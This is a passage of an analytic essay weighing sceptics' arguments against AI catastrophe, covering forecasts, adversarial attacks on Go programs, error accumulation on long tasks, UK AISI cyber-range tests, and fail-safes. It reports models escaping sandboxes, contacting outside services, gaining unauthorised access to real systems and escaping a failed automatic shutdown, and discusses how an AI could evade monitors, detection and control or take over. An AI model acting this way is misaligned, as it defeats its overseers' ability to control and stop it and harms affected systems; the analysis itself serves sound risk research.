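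People who expected powerful AI soon have a longer history of error. In 1965 Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an "ultraintelligent" machine in the twentieth century. In the same year Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In 1993 the writer Vernor Vinge predicted that the means of creating superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. All three dates passed. These forecasters had no measured trend to extrapolate and relied on a conviction that there was no fundamental obstacle. Their record is a reason to distrust arguments from principle about dates, and sceptics' arguments from principle as well.

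*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a more useful test because it describes events month by month. In the scenario, AI doubles the speed of a leading company's algorithmic progress by late 2026 and triples it in January 2027. AI systems take over the research during 2027, and superintelligence arrives by the end of the year. Early in 2026, its authors graded their predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the measurable ones had been about 65% as fast as predicted. By November, Mowshowitz judged from METR's findings that reality was several months ahead of the scenario.

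This judgement rests on comparing METR's estimate of the speed of overall progress with the scenario's figures, which concern algorithms alone. If algorithms and computing power normally contribute equally, and only algorithms speed up, then overall progress doubles when algorithms improve three times as fast. On those assumptions, October 2026 does look like the scenario's January 2027. But the low end of METR's interval is 1.3, which would mean that algorithms are improving only 1.6 times as fast as before and that reality is behind the scenario. If the change is a single step of the sort nostalgebraist describes, events will soon fall further behind the scenario. The scenario's most dramatic claims concern 2027, so its successes so far have been on the easier predictions.

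Some of the people most worried about AI underestimated how much it would speed up progress in 2026. According to Mowshowitz, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 that year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Recent forecasts have therefore been both too high and too low, though the sceptics' specific claims about what models could not do have proved least accurate.

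### From the trend to superintelligence

The trends remove one of the main supports for the remoteness objection, the impression that machines are hardly getting closer to human ability. For Ng's "hundreds of years" to be right, some obstacle would have to stop a measure that has been doubling several times a year, and nobody has identified one. A sceptic's estimate of twenty or thirty years to AGI is much easier to defend, because it would hold if AI kept improving at work that can be checked but lagged far behind in judgement, physical experiment and the unwritten parts of most jobs.

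The data can't settle whether progress will level off, partly because a curve that will later flatten looks exponential at first. METR declines to fit such a curve because it has seen no slowing, and because tiny differences in the early data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. These are sound reasons to prefer an exponential as a description of past progress, but that sensitivity also means the measurements contain almost no information about where the ceiling is.

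Forecasters who start from similar evidence disagree. In February 2026 Thomas Kwa, who had led the original study of time horizons, used a model with eight parameters to predict that AI would do 99% of AI research by about 2032. Todd extrapolated Anthropic's figures for research led by Claude and projected nearly full automation by the end of 2027. Even the later date is very soon by the standards of the remoteness objection, but both forecasts depend on the assumption that the last and hardest parts of research will be automated at the same rate as the first.

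METR's scale also can't measure superintelligence, because it measures tasks by how long they take people, and a task that no person can do has no length. An agent with a time horizon of a year could do what one person does in a year, perhaps very fast and in a million copies, and that might be enough to transform the world. Whether it would also be superintelligent depends on abilities that time horizons don't measure. AI results in mathematics in 2026 show that machines can surpass the human level in one field, but it is still an inference that they can do so in the rest of human thought.

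## Experiments on how easily AI systems fail

Go programs overtook the best human players about ten years before AI systems proved theorems, in 2026, that had defeated the best mathematicians. Researchers have therefore had time to look for ways a superhuman Go program can fail, and they found one that an amateur can easily avoid. The Go experiments test for fragility in the sense of poor performance on unfamiliar material. Experiments with puzzles and simulated computer networks test whether small errors ruin long tasks.

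### A superhuman Go program that loses to a weak one

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them completely. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo had learned by playing against itself. The researchers trained an opponent solely against a copy of KataGo that did not learn from its defeats. The opponent could find out what KataGo's network would do in any position, but it could not see the numbers inside the network.

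The opponent first learned to exploit the end of the game, which comes when both players pass. It got KataGo to pass too early, while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer play. It won 99.9% of games this way against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead, but these wins were close to a technicality. After the researchers added a rule against passing early, the opponent lost all of its next 1,000 games.

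They then repeated the training against the repaired program and found a more serious weakness. The new opponent gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. It won 97% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions before each move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any person. When KataGo examined ten million positions, which can take a good home computer more than an hour a move, the opponent still won 72% of 50 games. Training the opponent took about 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo.

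The opponent is bad at Go, and human amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo only by creating a kind of position that KataGo misjudges. A Go expert on the research team learned the trick from the game records and used it without a computer's help, winning more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo program on a public server. The expert even won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have used the trick against several other leading programs. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before it lost the ring.

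The most likely cause is that KataGo learned by playing against copies of itself, so it mostly saw positions that its own style of play produces. If both copies misjudge rings of stones, neither exploits the other's mistake, and training doesn't correct it. In theory, an idealised form of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions and real training covers a tiny fraction of them. Training also improves average results, which very rare positions hardly affect, but an attacker can search for those positions.

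KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions with rings of stones. The opponent that had been beating KataGo soon stopped winning. After more training, that opponent won 47% of 400 games against the improved KataGo, using a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* One was the developer's extra practice, which had continued for about another year. A new opponent, trained with 6% as much computing power as the resulting program, won 91% of games against it. The opponent made KataGo give away two stones when the rules prevented it from recapturing, so it didn't need a ring. KataGo was examining 512 positions a move, well above the 64 it needs for superhuman play, but the attack worked less well when it examined many more.

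The researchers also trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The final defender usually beat every earlier attacker, but a freshly trained one won 81% of games against it, again at 512 positions a move and with less than 5% of the defender's computing power. They then built a Go program around a different type of neural network, and it was also vulnerable to the ring. This makes the type of network an unlikely cause and leaves self-play as the main suspected cause. To a person, these rings look much the same and call for the same response, but the programs seemed to learn a separate response to each variation.

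These results concern programs from 2022 to 2024, and later ones may be sturdier. Wang and colleagues thought that much more training of this kind might eventually make KataGo impractical to exploit, and attacks did become harder as the defences improved. Later research has made it easier to find weak spots in other systems. Each attack in *Adversarial Policies* took a long training run to find, whereas *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a doctoral thesis, describes MADRID, a method that trains no opponent and instead searches for situations in which a game-playing system goes wrong. Go should also be one of the easier settings for building a sturdy system, since an attacker can make only legal moves and it is always clear who won. The experiments refute the idea that great ability automatically removes elementary mistakes, but they can't show how common such weak spots are in systems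 that learned in other ways.

### Puzzles that grow until the models fail

Language models learn first from human writing, so their weaknesses may differ from KataGo's. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (June 2025) tested them on puzzles that could be made larger without changing the rules. They concentrated on reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, including OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

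In the Tower of Hanoi, the best-known of the four puzzles, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a resting place and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution takes 2*ⁿ* − 1 moves, so each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat without leaving certain combinations together. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

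On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds solved almost none of the large ones. As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models also began to write out less of their working, although they were well below their length limit. Even when given the exact procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi, they failed at about the same size. The researchers concluded that the models had not learned to reason in a way that carries over to harder problems.

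The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), which Lawsen acknowledges was written largely by an AI model. Lawsen makes three main objections. First, some models had recognised the pattern and stopped on purpose, with remarks such as "to avoid making this too long". Second, the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs had no solution because the boat was too small, so the test marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. Third, when Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded, though there were too few trials for a precise figure. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which re-examines two of the puzzles, also treats the unsolvable cases as a serious flaw in the original test.

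The objection that some of the puzzles were impossible is right, but it doesn't explain all the failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed on River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves, although it almost always solved a Tower of Hanoi that takes 31. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the model was trained on few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles because they are rare on the internet. If so, the model is fragile on unfamiliar material, but nobody outside Anthropic can check its training data.

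Limits on output length explain even less. Lawsen estimates that each Hanoi move takes about ten tokens, so an eight-disk solution needs about 2,550. The models could write 64,000 tokens but failed far below that limit. Lawsen accepts this and suggests that they were choosing to stop early. Writing a program is also a different task from carrying out hundreds of moves, because the standard program is short and appears in many textbooks. But the program is the more relevant test of what an agent could do in practice, since a real agent would be free to write one.

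The word "collapse" can also make the result sound stranger than it is. Suppose a model gets 99.9% of its moves right and never corrects a mistake. It would solve 97% of five-disk puzzles, 77% of eight-disk puzzles, 36% of ten-disk puzzles and fewer than 2% of twelve-disk puzzles. The share of puzzles solved drops steeply because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, even though the model is equally good at every move.

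Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however, failed somewhat differently. With ten disks it made more than a hundred correct moves before its first error, but with twelve disks it made an error before the fiftieth move. Its early moves had evidently become less reliable because the whole puzzle was longer. The best evidence on whether later models do the same comes from *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), which reports four experiments on a different task. Zhao gave two downloadable reasoning models problems in which a program could check each step. When the problems required twice as many steps, the models became less accurate on the first steps, even though these were the same in both versions. Much of the drop came from the longer lists that the models had to consult. The strongest models of 2026 may be less affected, but for any model that is affected, a success rate measured on short tasks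 will give too high an estimate for long ones.

### How errors accumulate, and what repairing them does

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never repairs a mistake completes a hundred steps 37% of the time. Most real tasks don't divide into equal steps, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, expressed the same idea in terms of time. Suppose an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, where a minute means a minute of a skilled person's work. Its chance of finishing a task of length *t* is then

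probability of success = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

where *h* is its 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Like a radioactive atom, the agent has a half-life. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's.

Rearranging the formula gives the longest task that the agent can complete with probability *p*:

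length = *h* × ln *p* ÷ ln 0.5

The time horizon at 80% success is 0.32 of the horizon at 50%, and at 99% it is about one seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours could therefore do five hours of work with 80% reliability, but only 14 minutes with 99%. This is good support for the sceptic's view that a system can have an impressive time horizon even if nobody would trust it to work alone.

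However, the 70-fold gap between the 50% and 99% horizons is only a reason to expect a delay. The 99% horizon would reach today's 50% horizon after about six doublings, which would take about three and a half years at the seven-month doubling time that METR first measured, or a little over two years at the newer rate of 4.3 months. Both estimates assume that the trend continues and that the 99% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon. METR did not have enough data to check the second assumption.

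Ord thought the roughly constant failure rate suggested that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes, since a single failed part seemed to ruin the whole task. People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. About half of them succeeded at tasks lasting an hour and a half, which would imply a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but the actual rate was above 20%. People may be better at correcting themselves, or the figures may combine results from people of different skill levels.

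Zhao reports that Ord changed his position in 2026, concluding that agents' failure rates probably fall as a task goes on. Zhao argues that the data can't show this, because some tasks are harder than others of the same length. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and ten hours on the rest. It will succeed at 72% of one-hour tasks. A single constant failure rate that gave 72% success on one-hour tasks would give 4% on ten-hour tasks, but this agent succeeds at 25% of them, almost all of the easier kind. The agent therefore seems to become more reliable during a task, even though its failure rate on each task is constant.

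How quickly an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer matters a great deal for the fragility objection, because overthrowing human control would take far longer than any task in METR's tests. If an agent's failure rate is constant over time, it will succeed about once in a thousand attempts on a task ten times as long as its 50% horizon. On METR's own curve, success falls more slowly. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, as is typical in METR's measurements, the same agent succeeds 12% of the time. Ord found that the two curves fitted METR's 2025 results about equally well. The measurements therefore can't show whether the chance of success on very long tasks is negligible or worrying, and the curves may not hold so far beyond the tasks METR measured.

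An agent that gets 1% of steps wrong will fail less often if it notices and repairs some of those errors before they do lasting damage, because only unrepaired errors can make it fail.

| Errors repaired | Success over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps | Over 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 90% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Each tenfold cut in unrepaired errors allows a task about ten times as long. The agent doesn't have to notice each error when it happens. Suppose it divides a thousand steps into ten stages, can tell at the end of each stage whether something has gone wrong, and can retry the stage if so. Each stage takes 2.7 attempts on average, so the agent will almost certainly finish, with less than three times the work.

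Agents have become better at recovering from errors. When Kwa and colleagues read failed attempts, they found that a later model was much more likely than a 2023 version of GPT-4 to change its approach after an error instead of repeating the failed action. But trying again achieves little if the agent fails for the same reason every time. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Nguyen and Fithian, in which repeated attempts by the same agent at the same task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If the attempts had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. KataGo's blind spot is an extreme example, since the program could not correct an error that it did not recognise until it was too late. An agent's blind spots therefore limit how many of its accumulating errors it can repair.

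### Long tasks on simulated networks

Breaking into a computer network takes many steps that depend on one another, so it is a good practical test of whether errors accumulate. The British government's AI Security Institute builds simulated networks for this purpose. In one 32-step exercise, the average number of steps a model completed on a fixed budget rose from 1.7 in August 2024 to 9.8 in February 2026. Increasing the budget tenfold improved results by as much as 59%, which suggests that models used some of the extra time to recover from failed attempts.

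In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish this exercise, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. The model finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. A constant 96% chance of success at each step would give about the same completion rate. The system is still unreliable by the standards of the fragility objection, and the network was small and weakly defended.

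By December the same institute had a very different result on a much harder exercise. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the institute's new network had stronger protections and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the network took five months to build, with help from a security company. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated technical fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth attempt. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI's chief executive said that the institute had expected the exercise to remain unsolved for much longer.

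Twelve successes in a row don't show that a system never fails, since one with a true success rate of 78% would achieve the same run about once in twenty tries. Even so, this result is hard to reconcile with the view that a single error ruins the whole attempt. A median attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra used 73 million tokens. Suppose the model wrote only 1% of them and read the rest. If one wrong token were always fatal, the model would have to make fewer than one error in about three million tokens to succeed even 78% of the time. It is far more plausible that it made many errors and recovered from them. AISI observed the models forming hypotheses, testing them with experiments, and building or repairing their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier exercises.

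*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several conditions that favoured the models. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off, as they would be for a thief who had stolen the model but not for an ordinary customer. The network had automatic protection but no people or AI systems to respond to an attack, and some standard protections were off for technical reasons. A mistake in the set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was also small and had no real users, unlike most companies' networks, so the result doesn't show how likely the models would be to succeed against a real one.

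The lack of defenders in AISI's exercise matters most for the fragility objection, because an agent could fail at something, learn from the failure and try again without anyone noticing. If an attack includes a hundred such failures, and each gives an active defender a 1% chance of noticing the attack, the agent escapes notice 37% of the time. If the chance is 5%, it escapes notice in only about one attempt in 170. Against active defenders, then, each error adds to the risk of detection even if the agent later repairs it. AISI's exercise shows that models can work through a long technical task without help, but not whether they could do so while people were trying to stop them.

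GPT-6 Astra did less well on another security test. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tested the model with OpenAI, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but the 140 unsolved challenges make it unlikely that the model has a general ability to get through any defence.

### Who benefits from a weak spot

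Sceptics can take some comfort from the Go experiments. A system that tried to overpower humanity would have to succeed against many different opponents, who might need only one trick it could not handle. A developer would also have better access to its own model than the researchers had to KataGo. It could search a frozen copy for as long as it liked to find situations in which the model reliably failed, and keep them secret in case it needed them. If the search took only 6% or 14% of the computing power used in training, as it did in Go, a large company could afford it.

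To use a weak spot against a dangerous system, people would have to find it in time. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had played against it, but as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had used the ring trick before their experiments. People would also have to steer the system into the weak spot. A Go player can do this because the rules oblige both sides to keep playing on the same board, but a system that had escaped human control could avoid unfavourable situations or work through many copies. The researchers could also lose thousands of practice games without consequences. People facing a dangerous system might not be able to practise safely, and a weakness they found in an earlier version might be gone from the one they faced.

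Risk researchers see the same experiments as a reason for more concern. A company may put a system in charge of something important because it performs excellently on average, and only later discover that it fails catastrophically in rare cases. Wang and colleagues give automated trading and self-driving vehicles as examples.

Weak spots also let people use a capable model for purposes its developer has forbidden. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that used tricks to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a substantial improvement, but the model itself still failed to refuse 8.5% of the requests. An attacker can try many tricks and needs only one to work, although OpenAI also monitors accounts and puts tighter limits on those it considers risky. The abilities that AISI measured with the safeguards off are therefore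 partly available to anyone who can get round those safeguards.

If a developer uses one AI model to monitor another, the monitor may have blind spots too. A more capable model could search for them much as the Go researchers' opponent searched for KataGo's, and that opponent won without being good at Go. The sceptic's hope depends on the dangerous system having the weaknesses and on people finding them first. These experiments give no reason to think that is more likely than the reverse.

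## What systems in use show about fragility and dependence on people

Many sceptics expect that even very capable AI systems would depend on people, and that this dependence would keep us safe. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the fullest account of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025.

### AI as a normal technology

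Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as a normal technology, a category in which they include electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy over several decades, as people turn new methods into products and then reorganise their work around them. They argue that AI's risks, like its benefits, arise mainly when people use it, so a sudden improvement in a laboratory's model would not cause an equally sudden increase in danger.

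Reliability takes much longer to achieve than ability. The program AlphaZero became better than any human at chess and other board games within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve by learning from experience, but they took more than two decades to develop. Developers had to expand road trials gradually because a mistake could kill somebody.

Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which does not help a doctor who has not yet noticed the condition.

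People also adopt new tools more slowly than one would expect from headlines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they rebuilt their factories around production lines, nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. They accept that capability may increase indefinitely but think that people can limit power. Engineers already know several ways to do this, such as giving a program access only to what it needs for its task, installing cut-outs that stop it when it crosses a safety limit, making its actions reversible, and having simpler, more reliable systems monitor it. In September 2025 the pair wrote in their newsletter,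 also called AI as Normal Technology, that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They argue that many of the limits lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

They expect businesses to keep control of AI because poorly controlled AI makes too many costly mistakes. They leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large omission because armed forces may value speed more than caution and may put AI in charge of weapons.

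### The critics' replies

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project (the group behind *AI 2027*), replies that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, while the boldest will determine how fast AI is adopted. Hospitals may take years to buy a sepsis tool, but 76% of doctors in one study already used ChatGPT in making clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions.

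Both sides can be right about the numbers, because a doctor who asks ChatGPT one question a week counts as a user but adds almost nothing to the hours of use. But the most important users for existential risk are the AI companies, which can use their own models without the kind of approval a hospital board gives. Anthropic's estimate that its models led about a quarter of its research in August 2026 suggests that adoption there has been fast. Slow adoption elsewhere gives little protection against a danger that begins inside such a company.

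The critics also dispute the lesson drawn from the long delay in self-driving cars. Because teenagers learn to drive in months, the critics attribute the delay to the amount of data that present methods need, which better methods may reduce. But teenagers have already spent sixteen years learning to see and move, and the public probably tolerates more accidents from them than from a machine.

The two sides disagree less about control than their titles suggest. The AI Futures Project agrees that monitoring and restricted access are valuable while AI is close to the human level, and in its own scenario a mediocre control system helps humanity survive. It doubts that such measures would hold against a much more capable system. Good passwords can protect a firm from ordinary criminals, but a hostile intelligence service will find another way in. Intelligence services therefore also check whether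 their own agents are loyal, which is the equivalent of alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI will not become much more capable than people who use AI.

Other critics object to the word "normal". *AI is not normal technology* argues that gradual early effects would not make AI continuous with past technologies. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* questions whether the word suits a view that seems to allow for something like AGI within a few decades. If that reading is right, Narayanan and Kapoor give little support to the remoteness objection, and their confidence depends almost entirely on people keeping control.

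Events in July 2026 tested Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the risks come from use rather than development. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI said that models had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, during testing and had compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The harm came from the developer's own tests and did not depend on customers adopting anything. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that giving a model tools is a kind of use, and that the failure lay in the restrictions around the model, which they want companies to strengthen. This is a fair answer, but it makes their position less reassuring, because it means a jump in ability can be dangerous at once, inside the laboratory.

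Strengthening the restrictions has also proved hard, though it may not require a scientific breakthrough. OpenAI admitted in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had not monitored all the training and test runs in which models used tools. It described "great cost and delays" in securing its research computers, and estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use.

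### Intelligence and control of the physical world

The journalist Timothy B. Lee concedes more to the risk researchers than Narayanan and Kapoor do. He expects AI to progress fast enough that people should start taking superintelligence seriously, and he thinks developers may well be unable to predict or control what a trained system will do. But he doubts that such a system could become powerful enough to kill everyone. He argues this in *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review in Understanding AI of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

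Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a trained AI system, like the product of evolution, is too complex to predict in detail. Timothy Lee uses the same point against their claim that a superintelligence could master biology in about a week. Living things, wars and elections are also very complex, he argues, so even a superintelligence would need to experiment, as Pinker argues too. It would also start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies. The physicist Leo Szilard realised in 1939 that a nuclear bomb might be possible, but building one took tens of thousands of people and billions of dollars, and President Truman decided how to use it.

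The Manhattan Project example shows that a brilliant idea does not bring power by itself. It is less informative about an AI system that could run as millions of copies, because those copies could do much of the project's thinking, though none of its physical work. The scientists also had no plan to seize power from Truman, so the fact that they didn't is weak evidence that a determined group could not.

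His best argument is that people would have AI of their own. Anyone who copies the moves of a strong chess program has an even chance against that same program. He therefore asks whether the best AI would be far more intelligent than humans advised by the second-best AI. If rival companies catch up within months, as he expects, the gap would usually be small. But the advice helps only if the second-best AI gives it honestly and doesn't share the weaknesses that the attacker exploits. Several leading Go programs had the same blind spot for rings of stones, and AI companies train their models in similar ways.

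In September 2026 Gary Marcus complained that nobody has explained convincingly how a superintelligence would kill everyone, which fits his earlier views. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development but did not sign a later statement about extinction, according to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023). At the time he could imagine people using AI to manipulate markets, others wrongly blaming Russia, and the dispute escalating into nuclear war. "Extinction? I don't know," he said, as quoted in Briefly's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*.

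The lack of a convincing story is some evidence against concern, because people have been trying to write one for years. Risk researchers often reply that a weak chess player can predict that a stronger one will win without knowing how. Timothy Lee rejects the comparison because chess players start with equal forces and can see the whole board. He is right that chess exaggerates the value of intelligence. Marcus, however, asks for more than the case for concern requires, because a system that left people alive but permanently powerless would also cause an existential catastrophe.

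### "We would switch it off"

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model in training was working on a search task with a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot for help with a research question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

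OpenAI had prepared a safety case for this work, a structured argument that the risks were acceptable. The company admitted that the safety case assumed the model could not reach the live internet, in a statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. This was its second pause in three months.

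In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a new halt system that connects to every job in which the company's researchers run a model and stops the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the halt system itself breaks down, the models stop too. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this kind of fail-safe.

The sceptic can point out that a company noticed a problem, stopped the model and then suspended important research at its own expense. Stopping a model should now be fast, so most of the remaining delay is in noticing a problem and deciding whether to act. Under the rules that OpenAI set in August, the monitoring system should issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and staff should pause the run if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. If everything works, a suspicious run therefore lasts little more than an hour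 after detection, compared with the 15.4 hours that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed to break into the British government's hardest simulated network.

But the 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides to act, and a system with the goal of staying on would try to prevent that decision. The automatic stop failed on the September model even though the model was looking for an answer to a research question and TechSpot describes no attempt to hide or to resist the shutdown. The new system also covers only OpenAI's research computers, so it couldn't stop a stolen copy or a model that other people had downloaded to their own machines.

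People must also be willing to use the switch. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that the September pause applied to internal research, while ChatGPT and the service for outside developers ran as usual. Turning off a system that hospitals and banks relied on would do immediate harm, and the people responsible would have to weigh that harm against a danger they might not be sure of.

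We know about the September case because OpenAI's monitoring caught it and the company published a report. An escape that the monitoring missed would not have been reported. Anthropic's disclosures have a similar limitation. The company reviewed more than 141,000 runs of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. According to 北京商报, two affected companies noticed nothing unusual until Anthropic told them. The three incidents amount to about one in 47,000 runs, but they happened after a mistake had given the models internet access. A rate that shows how often models misbehave when they have the chance would count only the runs with that access, which may be far fewer than 141,000.

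People have so far been able to switch off the AI systems they wanted to switch off. None of those systems is known to have been capable of making a determined effort to stop them, so this record is weak evidence about whether people could switch off a system that was.

### "It needs us for power, chips and repair"

Timothy Lee argued in May 2023, in Understanding AI's *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*, that a machine nobody could switch off would still need electricity and spare parts. If a virus killed everyone who worked for Google, Amazon and the big telephone companies, the internet would soon fail, and so would any superintelligence connected to it. Few if any robots at the time could repair power lines or replace broken servers, and the robots needed people to mend them. Lee conceded that this could change within a few decades.

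Robots have improved since then. Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. Language models not designed for robots can also control them to some extent. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave several of these models a simulated humanoid and ten tasks. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

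The systems in these trials are still far from independent of people. Google chose the factory task and called the trial a proof of concept. Packing parts is also much more predictable than finding a fault in a flooded cable tunnel. If a repair took twenty steps and a robot managed each of them 96% of the time without correcting its mistakes, it would finish only 44% of repairs. Simulated robots don't wear out or need spare parts, so the second result is even weaker evidence about maintenance. The claim that AI needs people for its physical upkeep is therefore true in 2026 and will probably remain true for some years. But the results suggest that "a few decades" could be too long an estimate.

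Holden Karnofsky, who has directed much of the charitable funding for AI safety, replies in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems without robot bodies could recruit human allies, for example by deceiving or threatening them, or by sincerely promising to treat them well later. Timothy Lee doubts that this would work, because the system would need conspirators who stayed loyal and kept its secrets for months or years, and people rarely feel such loyalty to someone they have never met. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly predict that AI will be no better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They point out that subjects in existing tests of persuasion were asked to give up a £20 bonus at most.

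It is reasonable to doubt that people would help an AI system with a plan that requires secrecy or sacrifice, as building a weapon might, but keeping a computer centre running requires neither. A system with money would need employees much more than followers. Technicians who replace servers for good pay are acting in their own interest, and they already do this work for owners they may never have met.

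Timothy Lee also uses past attacks on infrastructure to suggest that software alone can do only limited physical damage. In 2015, hackers cut off power to about 200,000 Ukrainians, but workers restored it within hours by bypassing the computers. An expert he consulted named this as one of the three most important such attacks in 15 years. Lee concludes that even if such attacks were 100 times as common, or about twenty a year, and ten times as damaging, they would be a nuisance rather than an existential threat. He is probably right about twenty separate attacks, but repair crews who can deal with one blackout at a time might not cope with twenty at once. The attackers also had limited aims, so these cases don't show how much damage someone without such limits could do.

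An AI system that depends on people has a reason not to kill them only if it understands that dependence and cares about its own future. A fragile system might overestimate how long it could run without people, and its later collapse would not undo the deaths it had caused.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slower danger in *Gradual Disempowerment*, one that wouldn't require any AI system to deceive or attack anybody. Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does more of this work, they will have less reason to do what people want. Each step can be sensible for whoever takes it. A company replaces its staff because machines are cheaper, and its competitors have to follow. Politicians who rely on AI for advice gain an advantage over those who don't. People might keep the legal right to switch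 the machines off long after losing the influence to enforce it.

Timothy Lee thinks that any takeover would take decades, so people would have plenty of time to change course if they disliked the direction. The argument made by Kulveit and colleagues implies that people would be losing the ability to change course during those decades. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about inequality and the concentration of power, but they doubt that such harms would be existential. The evidence for either view is thin. States that live on oil revenue need their taxpayers less and are often less responsive to their citizens, although political scientists dispute how much oil causes this. Today's economy can't show which view is right, because it still needs human workers almost everywhere.

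### "Early failures will warn us"

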